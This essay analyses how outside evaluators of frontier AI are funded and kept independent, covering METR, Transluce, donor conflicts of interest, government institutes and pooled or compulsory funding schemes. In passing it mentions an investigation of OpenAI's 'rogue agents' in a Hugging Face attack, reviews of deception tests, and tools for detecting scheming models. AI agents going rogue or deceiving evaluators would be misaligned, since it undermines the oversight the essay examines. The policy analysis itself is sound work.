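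While METR was assessing Anthropic, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also mentions a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

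AEF-1 also rules out financial control by the developer under evaluation, but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns those shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's stake could bias an evaluator toward harshness, and the developer might cite that possible bias to dismiss justified criticism.

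Other gaps involve relatives, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before assessing the company, and argues that no question on the checklist would reveal this. He also criticizes AEF-1 for not requiring disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies.

AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, which an honest evaluator would take to cover a job offer. METR disclosed the job talks with Anthropic in its report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. But readers still have to guess how much the talks mattered. METR could have taken the person off the project, as American accounting firms must when a member of an audit team discusses a job with the client.

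Personal ties are harder to avoid. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluating their models.

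This is a good reason not to ban former employees of developers from evaluation, but it doesn't justify leaving their earlier jobs off a checklist. An evaluator can disclose four years of employment history in a few lines without losing any expertise. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded evaluators include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so at least one developer has accepted that the issue needs rules.

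Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 does not address evaluators' fear of losing future access. It would be hard for any disclosure form to do so, because every evaluator that needs a developer's permission would have to disclose the same thing.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic, and gives several reasons besides Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. And although METR refuses cash, it accepts free tokens, which are Anthropic's main product.

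Gyges objects most to a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't tell them to leave, whereas METR is a nonprofit whose employees are inside Anthropic because the company wants them there.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR's November reports, which weaken the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to contradict it. The reports also show that a small team can find something important, as one METR employee had already done in March. But a few people can't watch everything a company of thousands does, so METR's silence on a subject isn't evidence that nothing is wrong.

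The November reports support Gyges's argument about authority. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it couldn't publish most of the evidence or require the company to change anything. METR also warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight. An outside evaluator without legal powers can usefully inform the public about a developer, but Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors implied more authority than that.

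### Making access harder to take away

A developer has less leverage over an evaluator if the two agree on the terms of access before the evaluator finds anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A developer that wanted to punish an evaluator would then have to end an arrangement the public knew about, rather than simply decline to schedule another visit. If a serious problem remained unresolved, the evaluator could take it to the board or, in time, to a government body.

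OpenAI's agreement with Transluce shows why short periods of access are a problem. The two organizations intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for broader access while it finishes its report on the pilot, and a harsh report could make those negotiations harder.

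## Are donors or governments a cleaner source of money?

An evaluator with guaranteed access would still have to pay its staff. If developers' fees compromise it, the main alternatives are donors and governments, but they have interests too. Some of the largest donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies, and governments want those companies' business. The same questions therefore apply to donors and governments as to developers: how much money they can supply, how long the funding will last, whether they gain when a developer does, and who can hold them to account.

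### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR refuses both payment from AI companies and gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees," according to METR's *Why donate?* The words "at the direction of" cover donor-advised funds, which many rich people use for their giving. These are charitable accounts that a sponsor legally owns but normally pays out as the donor recommends. Without those words, an Anthropic researcher could fund METR through such an account, because the gift would technically come from the sponsor.

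METR has become stricter about whose donations it accepts. In an older fundraising post, it said it was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By March 2026, its rule excluded companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* METR told Transformer that it was usually stricter than this rule in practice and had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality."

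METR says it relies on independent donors so that people can trust its findings more and so that it can choose the research it considers most promising, instead of running the particular test a client has bought. No developer paid for the research behind METR's best-known finding, that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

The rule makes it harder for METR to grow. METR says its main constraint is hiring, where it competes with developers, and that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree. The people who best understand METR's work and can most easily afford to support it often work for developers, so METR has to raise the money elsewhere.

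METR accepts free tokens and access to models, and in an older post it listed free access as one reason it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." If it refused the tokens, developers would still control its access.

METR lists a varied group of donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But the donor list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor pays for most of METR's work.

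### Transluce takes employees' gifts and discloses them

Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, accepts money that METR would refuse. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, all of which it could spend as it liked. It received no money directly from developers and has never done a paid evaluation, though its policy would allow both.

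Losing 38% of its revenue would probably force Transluce to lay people off. But a developer can't simply order its employees to stop giving. The risk also depends on how many people at Anthropic gave the 32%, which Transluce doesn't disclose. If 40 people did, most of them would have to stop giving before Transluce lost much, but if only two did, losing one could do serious damage. Transluce also counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so someone who left Anthropic with a fortune in shares and donated a month later wouldn't appear in the 32%.

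Because Transluce is now working at OpenAI, its donors might be more likely to bias it toward harshness than leniency. Anthropic's employees gave it more than five times as much as OpenAI's did, and many of them presumably own shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Transluce promises to disclose with its findings any funding from the developer it is evaluating, that developer's immediate competitors, or their employees. It owns no shares in developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models.

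Matched gifts are harder to classify. Anthropic matches its employees' donations of shares with shares of its own, Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If an employee could send both halves to an evaluator, half the gift would be Anthropic's money, and Anthropic could end the matching program at any time. Transluce's policy should treat such money as coming from the company, but it doesn't mention matching.

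Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on it. If Transluce ever evaluated Anthropic while a third of its income came from Anthropic's staff, people could reasonably doubt that it met this condition. METR's rule is safer, but Transluce discloses more about how much it depends on people with a stake in the result. An evaluator could both refuse employees' gifts and publish the share of its budget that comes from its largest donor.

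### Donors who own shares in developers

Refusing gifts from employees still allows gifts from outside investors. The best-known case involves Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. It works with Coefficient Giving, which the couple co-founded and Tuna chairs, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient recommends almost all of the couple's grants and has also begun to direct other donors' money, including more than $200 million in 2025.

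Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In November 2025, Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million and reported that the couple had moved it into a nonprofit early that year. Tuna said this would let them put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." Neither the couple nor their foundation owned shares in OpenAI.

The couple have not said which nonprofit holds the Anthropic shares. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article in which their spokesman declined to name it. Good Ventures is an obvious guess, but the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* can't confirm it, because the latest ends in June 2024, before the transfer. At that point, Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets and had paid out $377 million in a year, about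 46 times METR's 2025 budget.

Coefficient's grants to evaluation groups are much easier to trace. It gave $36.6 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. It has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since 2022. But most of the money Coefficient has directed came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and no public record shows that Anthropic shares funded the grants to either group.

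These records don't establish Bass's (2026) claim on social media that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success because Good Ventures funds the organizations that fund METR. METR's list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient. The list is incomplete and includes funds that pool many people's money, so METR could still receive money from either one, but that wouldn't show that METR depends on that money.

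METR has clearer links to two other early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in it. METR has received donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, and donations from Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt and his wife founded. METR also thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which Anthropic named among the investors in its $30 billion funding round in early 2026.

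None of this shows how large the gifts were, or whether Tallinn and Schmidt still own their shares. With enough steps, anyone can connect most wealthy American donors to an AI company, particularly now that the public can buy shares in Anthropic. Asking how much a donor's shares could affect an evaluator is more useful than asking whether a connection exists.

### How much would a harsh report cost?

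Suppose a foundation keeps 30% of its assets in one developer's shares and pays for 20% of an evaluator's budget. The evaluator publishes a report that lowers the share price by 5%. The foundation's assets fall by 1.5%, and if it cuts all its grants in proportion, the evaluator loses 0.3% of its budget. For an organization with METR's 2025 budget, that would be about $25,000. A paid evaluator could easily lose 20 times as much if a client left.

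The evaluator would lose far more, about $1.6 million in this example, if the foundation retaliated by cutting off its funding. A foundation with $5 billion of the developer's shares might be tempted to do so, because the report would have cost it $250 million. The danger therefore comes mostly from possible retaliation by the donor rather than from the automatic effect of a lower share price.

Moskovitz seems unlikely to punish an evaluator for alarming findings about Anthropic. He told the *Times* that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing," and he gave up the chance to profit personally from the shares. But a lower share price would leave less money for the causes he supports, and other investors may be less worried about AI than he is.

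Bak-Coleman argues that it would miss the point to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charities, because independence depends on how the funding is structured and whether the public finds it credible, as well as on intentions. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" stood between them and their evaluators.

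It is reasonable to question donors whose wealth comes from the industry being scrutinized, but such donors can turn against that industry. The Rockefeller Family Fund, set up by descendants of Standard Oil's founder, helped pay for journalists to investigate what Exxon, one of Standard Oil's successors, had known about climate change. In 2016 the fund announced that it would sell its fossil fuel investments, including its Exxon shares, which made it harder to argue that it would go easy on the company.

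Moskovitz and Tuna could answer much of Bak-Coleman's criticism by naming the nonprofit that holds their shares and promising that none of its money will go to evaluators. They could easily afford this, because they have billions of dollars from other sources. Until they name it, readers can't check whether the people paying for an evaluation also own part of the company being evaluated.

Donors' shares could also make evaluators too harsh on a competitor. Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's most serious known incident with money from a funder whose founders had invested in Anthropic but not OpenAI. OpenAI itself chose Redwood, and none of this suggests that Redwood treated OpenAI unfairly. But if Redwood had investigated Anthropic, many people would have wanted to know about those shares, and the shares are just as relevant to an investigation of OpenAI.

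### When one donor pays for almost everything

A donor can have a lot of power over an evaluator without owning shares in it. Coefficient has supplied about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts. Epoch AI also earns money from clients, and it lists only donations of $70,000 or more, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower. Still, Epoch AI could probably survive losing OpenAI as a client much more easily than losing Coefficient.

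Donors' preferences also affect which groups exist. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at what is now Coefficient, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. Donors are entitled to make such choices, but when one donor dominates a field, work it dislikes may not happen at all. This affects watchdogs more than testers because watchdogs' work is more political. Coefficient has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots."

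The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed how quickly a large donor can disappear. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised large sums to AI safety and other causes through a charity, the Future Fund. When FTX went bankrupt, some groups never got the grants they expected, and others faced demands to return money. FTX had also invested $500 million in the AI developer Anthropic. The bankruptcy managers sold that stake for $884 million to help repay FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025).

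Gifts from Anthropic's employees should be safer than FTX's were, because the company has real products and revenue. Even if its shares crashed, charities wouldn't have to return donations made from money that employees had legitimately earned. But charities could still lose future donations, and an evaluator that had hired 30 people in a good year would have to find another way to pay them.

### What Anthropic's public listing changes

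Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could make funding much less scarce. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. In May, Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. About 0.04% of that would cover the $15 million that METR said its main lines of work could use in 2026.

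The money will take time to arrive. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Much of it will also go to causes such as global health and animal welfare, and some donors may not keep their promises, many of which aren't legally binding.

METR's rule would stop it from taking money directly from Anthropic's founders. But a founder could give to Coefficient, which could then decide on its own to fund METR. Whether the gift was made "at the direction of" an employee would depend on how much say the founder kept. A founder who gave to a general AI safety fund would have little influence over METR if they had no role in choosing the fund's grants, but much more if they advised it every year.

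Coefficient also has personal links to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy), now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That claim would be harder to maintain if Anthropic's employees became Coefficient's main donors.

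They may also be reluctant to fund groups that want to stop their employer's work. Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient, expects little of the money to reach organizations such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI. If the donations go mostly to evaluators that help developers manage risks, the public may hear less from people who think developers shouldn't take those risks at all.

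TNW raises a different worry, that the budget for scrutinizing AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices. If a serious accident made investors lose confidence in AI, donors would have less to give just when outside scrutiny was most needed.

But the listing also gives donors a way to avoid this. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so an early investor in Anthropic could say it had little choice but to hold them. Once restrictions on selling end, a foundation that keeps its shares will be choosing to keep the conflict of interest. It could instead sell $100 million of shares, put the money in government bonds and promise an evaluator $10 million a year for ten years. The evaluator's income would then not depend on Anthropic's share price or on the donor's opinion of the evaluator's latest report.

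The listing could also ease METR's shortage of experts, because some of Anthropic's employees will soon be rich enough to work for a nonprofit without worrying about the salary. They would have to sell their shares first, or stay away from any evaluation that could affect the share price. Evaluators inside Anthropic may learn things that would affect the price, so donors who own shares shouldn't see the evaluators' findings before the public does.

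OpenAI's shares have also created a large potential donor, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation controls OpenAI, and much of its roughly $130 billion in wealth is a 26% stake in the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Transluce treats the foundation's money as a developer's money, which is sensible because the foundation both oversees OpenAI and benefits when the company's value rises.

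### Government evaluators

Governments can pay for evaluation without depending on share prices or gifts. The UK AI Security Institute's £66 million a year is roughly ten times METR's 2025 budget, and METR counts the institute among its donors. The US started much smaller, with Congress setting aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That is only slightly more than METR's 2025 budget.

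Neither institute had the legal power to demand an unreleased model, although both were publicly funded. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, several developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. *Politico* reported the following April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the UK institute pre-release access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the US institute, and the two institutes later tested models from both companies before release. A government evaluator that relies on such agreements has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with developers, even though no developer pays it.

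Elections and policy changes can also alter what a government evaluator does. President Biden's administration created the US institute in 2023. In June 2025 President Trump's administration dropped the word "safety" from its name and gave it new priorities. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed body, CAISI, was told to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, among other tasks. An evaluator with that job has a secondary interest in American developers' success, even though it owns no shares in them.

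That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test the models, because anyone can download them. The findings may well be correct, but a reader outside the US could reasonably want someone else to repeat the tests.

The British government has mixed interests as well. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A minister who hopes Claude will make the government more efficient may not welcome a report that Claude is dangerous. The minister could do more damage than a disappointed donor, because a government institute usually has no other funder.

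Berger told Smith that government institutes in the US, the UK and other countries have struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy should build expertise until governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has trained. Berger runs a philanthropy, so he has an interest in this argument, but public salaries probably do make it hard to compete with developers for staff. METR has the same difficulty, even though it can raise salaries without government approval.

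Governments are easier to hold to account than donors. Legislators can question a minister about why an institute's budget fell or why it stopped studying a subject. Voters can also remove a government, but not the people who run a foundation. American foundations must publish their grants in tax filings, but these can appear long after the money has been spent, and donor-advised funds don't have to disclose which donor recommended a grant. Secrecy can weaken governments' advantage, since they may classify findings about weapons or hacking that a nonprofit would have published at least in part.

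A mixture of public and private money would protect an evaluator better than either alone. If a government and four unrelated donors each paid a fifth of its budget, the evaluator could survive an election or a stock market crash, and no single funder could easily silence it. It would still need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Only a government could change that, by passing a law that requires developers to give access.

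## Can developers pay without choosing or controlling the evaluator?

Developers could pay for far more evaluation than anyone funds now, and a law or contract could stop them from choosing who does it. How well this would protect evaluators depends on five decisions:

- who must pay
- how much each payer owes
- who picks the evaluator
- what triggers a payment
- who can end the funding

Getting four of these right may not be enough. For example, if developers can't choose their evaluators but can stop paying them after a harsh report, the evaluators still have a reason to be lenient.

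Kalkar and colleagues looked for lessons in six arrangements from other fields, which handle the five decisions very differently:

| Arrangement | Who pays | How much | Who picks the examiner | What triggers payment | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Public companies and brokers, by law | A share of the budget, based on size | The PCAOB picks which audits to inspect | A yearly bill | Congress |
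| FDA drug reviews | Drug companies, by law | Fees under a legal formula | The FDA | An application, plus yearly fees | Congress, which must renew the fees every five years |
| UK "skilled person" reviews | The firm under review | The cost of the review | The regulator or the firm | An order from the regulator | The regulator |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | About half each | The institute's research committee | Regular contributions | Either funder |
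| International Accord | Clothing brands that sign it | A sliding scale | The accord's own staff | Signing | Each brand, when its agreement expires |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Whatever Meta agrees to add | The Oversight Board picks its own members | Top-ups to a trust | Meta, once the trust's money runs out |

### Fees that companies can't refuse

American public companies pay fees to the PCAOB, which inspects their auditors. Any one company has little power over it, because the SEC approves its budget and fees, and a company that refuses to pay faces legal action. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls.

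Secure funding didn't prevent conflicts of interest arising from PCAOB employees' job prospects. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used stolen lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. According to the SEC, some of this information came from former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG, and some from a PCAOB employee who hoped to work there.

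The PCAOB's fees also leave the original conflict of interest in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. A similar body for AI could check evaluators' work, but someone else would have to pay the evaluators. Politicians can threaten an overseer even when companies can't. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, though the final law left this out.

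Drug companies pay the FDA fees to review their drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't choose the reviewers. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers and decide faster. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that safety withdrawals rose only slightly, from 3.1% of new drugs in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

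In return for the fees, companies got deadlines for the FDA's decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the data, but the researchers stood by their main conclusion. If they are right, the harm came from the deadlines attached to the fees. An AI levy could cause similar harm if lawmakers promised developers a verdict within, say, 30 days.

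Industry fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drug program. No single company can withdraw its money, but the agency negotiates its goals with the industry as a whole before each five-year renewal of the fees, and without them it would have to lay off many reviewers.

### Reviews that a regulator orders

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person." The firm always pays, but the FCA can choose the expert itself.

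In 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) appointed the consultancy Promontory to examine, at Royal Bank of Scotland's expense, how the bank had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory found widespread inappropriate treatment. A company's money can therefore pay for a damning report if someone else hires the investigator. However, the FCA first published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018.

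A regulator could use the same power after an AI accident, or when it doubted a developer's safety claims. But occasional reviews can't keep an evaluator's staff employed in between, so they would work better as a supplement to regular funding than as a replacement.

### Pools that companies join by choice

The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution harms people. One committee selects its research and another reviews the results, and neither answers to the sponsors. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked two American studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The researchers couldn't publish their participants' private medical data, but they let a team chosen by the institute reanalyze it. In 2000 that team largely confirmed the original findings, even though vehicle makers supplied about half of the institute's money. The reanalysis is a useful precedent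 for a second review of METR's redacted evidence about Anthropic.

Vehicle makers had a good reason to keep paying because their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency, supplied the other half of the money and was going to make rules about pollution whether or not they contributed. AI developers would have less reason to stay in a funding pool if no regulator were waiting for the results.

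The International Accord began in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands joined voluntarily, but the agreement was legally binding once they signed. Their fees paid for inspectors who worked for the accord, and the accord published the inspectors' findings. Unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to meet their obligations, and one settled for $2.3 million in 2018.

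However, several North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to join and set up their own program, which unions considered weaker. If AI developers could choose between two evaluation funds, some would probably choose the more lenient one, as bond issuers did with rating agencies.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The closest precedent from the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Meta's decisions to remove or leave up content on its platforms. Meta launched the board in 2019 and funds it through an irrevocable trust, which started with $130 million. Meta can't take back money it has put into the trust. The trust handles the payroll, reviews the budget and formally appoints and removes members, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). Nobody can end a member's contract without the trustees' consent.

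The Oversight Board has done substantial work under this arrangement. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 decisions that bound Meta. The Board also made over 300 recommendations that Meta was free to reject, and by its own count Meta adopted about 75% of them at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both Board members, so they have an interest in presenting it as a success, but others can check the decisions, which are public.

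The trust protects only the money Meta has already given. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the funding significantly that year, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop paying. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) describes this as the culmination of a year in which Meta dismantled much of its content moderation. Platformer's sources didn't describe the cuts as punishment for any decision, but a company can end oversight by withdrawing funding whether it is angry about a decision or is just losing interest.

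Eight weeks later, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough money to keep the Oversight Board running through 2028. Tolomia (2026) notes in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that nobody disclosed the amount. The announcement removed the immediate danger, but the Board will still depend on Meta's goodwill after 2028.

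Meta can also give the Oversight Board less work. Platformer reported that the company had recently been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. The board would still get cases from user appeals, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent source of unreleased models.

A founding member of the Oversight Board writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that relying on Meta's funding has not compromised the board's independence, but calls it a vulnerability and suggests an industry-wide fund. A developer could also remove this vulnerability by giving an overseer an endowment large enough to fund it permanently. If an endowment can safely spend 4% of its value each year, about $205 million would cover METR's 2025 budget forever. People might still distrust the overseer, as they did Philip Morris's foundation.

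### A compulsory fund with a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund for AI evaluation that combines features of these arrangements. A law would require companies to pay in advance and let the fund collect unpaid fees. Each company's fee would depend on how much evaluation its models were likely to need, based partly on how often they changed and how complex the assessments would be. A sliding scale would keep the fees proportionate for smaller firms.

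Two separately governed bodies would divide the work. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees. The administrator wouldn't see the evaluators' findings, because knowing them could make it less impartial.

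The money would pay for ordinary evaluations, shared research methods, help for new evaluators, public reporting and administration. A protected reserve would pay for repeating evaluations, retesting models and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto spending from it. It would permanently fund repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

To bid for a job, evaluators would submit a plan stating the question, the model version, their methods and the evidence they needed. A selection committee would check each plan's technical quality, security and staffing, and compare prices only among those that passed. If several evaluators qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. Checking quality first should make it harder to win a job with a cheap, low-quality plan.

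The administrator would pay in stages, such as when the evaluator finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted its final assessment. To be paid, the evaluator would have to use certified staff and follow its plan. It would earn nothing extra for favorable results or for finding more failures. Kalkar and colleagues would consider past quality reviews when assigning new jobs, rather than paying more for accuracy as the Gujarat experiment did.

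Paying evaluators to follow a plan could discourage them from investigating surprises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope, because some important problems become apparent only during an audit. Kalkar and colleagues would allow documented changes, but would require the oversight body to review any change in scope or budget that followed from a request for more access. An evaluator that discovered something alarming in its last week might run out of time while waiting for the review. The fund could reduce this problem by giving every evaluator a small sum to spend as it sees fit.

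Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions in their design don't exist yet. Several members of the group also work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a law that would fund it. Still, their design comes closer than any of the six existing models to separating payment from control, because a developer couldn't refuse to pay, choose its evaluator or make payment depend on the result.

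### Voluntary funds for AI

The AI Assessment Fund, which Tech Policy Press proposed in 2025, would not need a new law. Developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors. It would rotate assessors after a set period with one company and give them a protected way to report interference. The nonprofit would take advice from industry and civil society, partly to address the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool their money.

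If contributions were tied to capital spending, the fund would grow automatically as developers invested more. But a developer that rented its computers could pay much less than one that built its own data centers, even if their models were equally dangerous. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis. The bigger weakness is that no developer would have to join, and any member could leave.

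Developers have already created one small funding pool. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a collaboration launched in October 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared over $5 million. They included Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, the company that will lead Accenture's work at Anthropic.

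The AI Safety Fund shows that competing developers can pool money, but not that they will contribute enough. Anthropic alone expects to invest about 20 times the fund's total in its arrangement with Accenture every year. The fund's grants also pay for research, such as tools for detecting scheming models, rather than evaluations of each new model the funders build.

In 2025 the fund also lost its independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, which announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over. There is no evidence that developers arranged this or misused it, but grantees now depend on an organization that represents the companies whose models they study. A larger fund could name a backup administrator in advance.

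Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model, because they found little evidence about which would work best for AI. In January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year.

Their rules on independence would help no matter who pays for the audit. A lead auditor couldn't directly own shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they owned. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor, but couldn't lead the audit.

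Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client, but they doubt that the limits of 10% or 15% used in other professions would work for AI. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20% from each. A pooled fund avoids dependence on any one developer, but the fund itself could become the evaluator's only client. Evaluators would then need protection from the fund's administrator too, such as a right to appeal if it stopped giving them work.

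Insurers could also choose evaluators and pay them from developers' premiums. Brundage and colleagues like this option because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. A developer might look for an insurer that asks few questions, but that insurer would eventually have to pay claims for the risks it missed. This works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer that can't cover the losses is itself "judgment proof."

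### What happens if one developer withdraws?

Much depends on who can end the funding. Suppose five developers have combined revenue of $200 billion a year and each pays 0.1% of its revenue into a $200 million fund. Developer A pays $80 million, B $60 million, C $30 million, D $20 million and E $10 million. The fund buys 40 assessments of unreleased models at $5 million each, eight per developer, and assigns them among ten evaluators by lottery. After a harsh report, B decides to withdraw.

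| | Before B withdraws | Voluntary pool | Levy with compulsory access | Levy without compulsory access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's yearly payment | $60 million | $0 | $60 million | $60 million |
| Total fund | $200 million | $140 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Assessments of B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Assessments of each other developer | 8 | 7 | 8 | Up to 10 |

When B leaves the voluntary pool, the fund loses $60 million but saves only the $40 million it would have spent assessing B. The other four developers must either accept one fewer assessment or pay about 14% more to keep all eight. Some may then wonder why they should keep paying when B doesn't.

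Larger developers would have more power over a voluntary fund. If E left instead of B, the fund would lose $10 million but save $40 million, leaving $30 million more to assess the others. The administrator would therefore have much more reason to avoid offending A or B than E.

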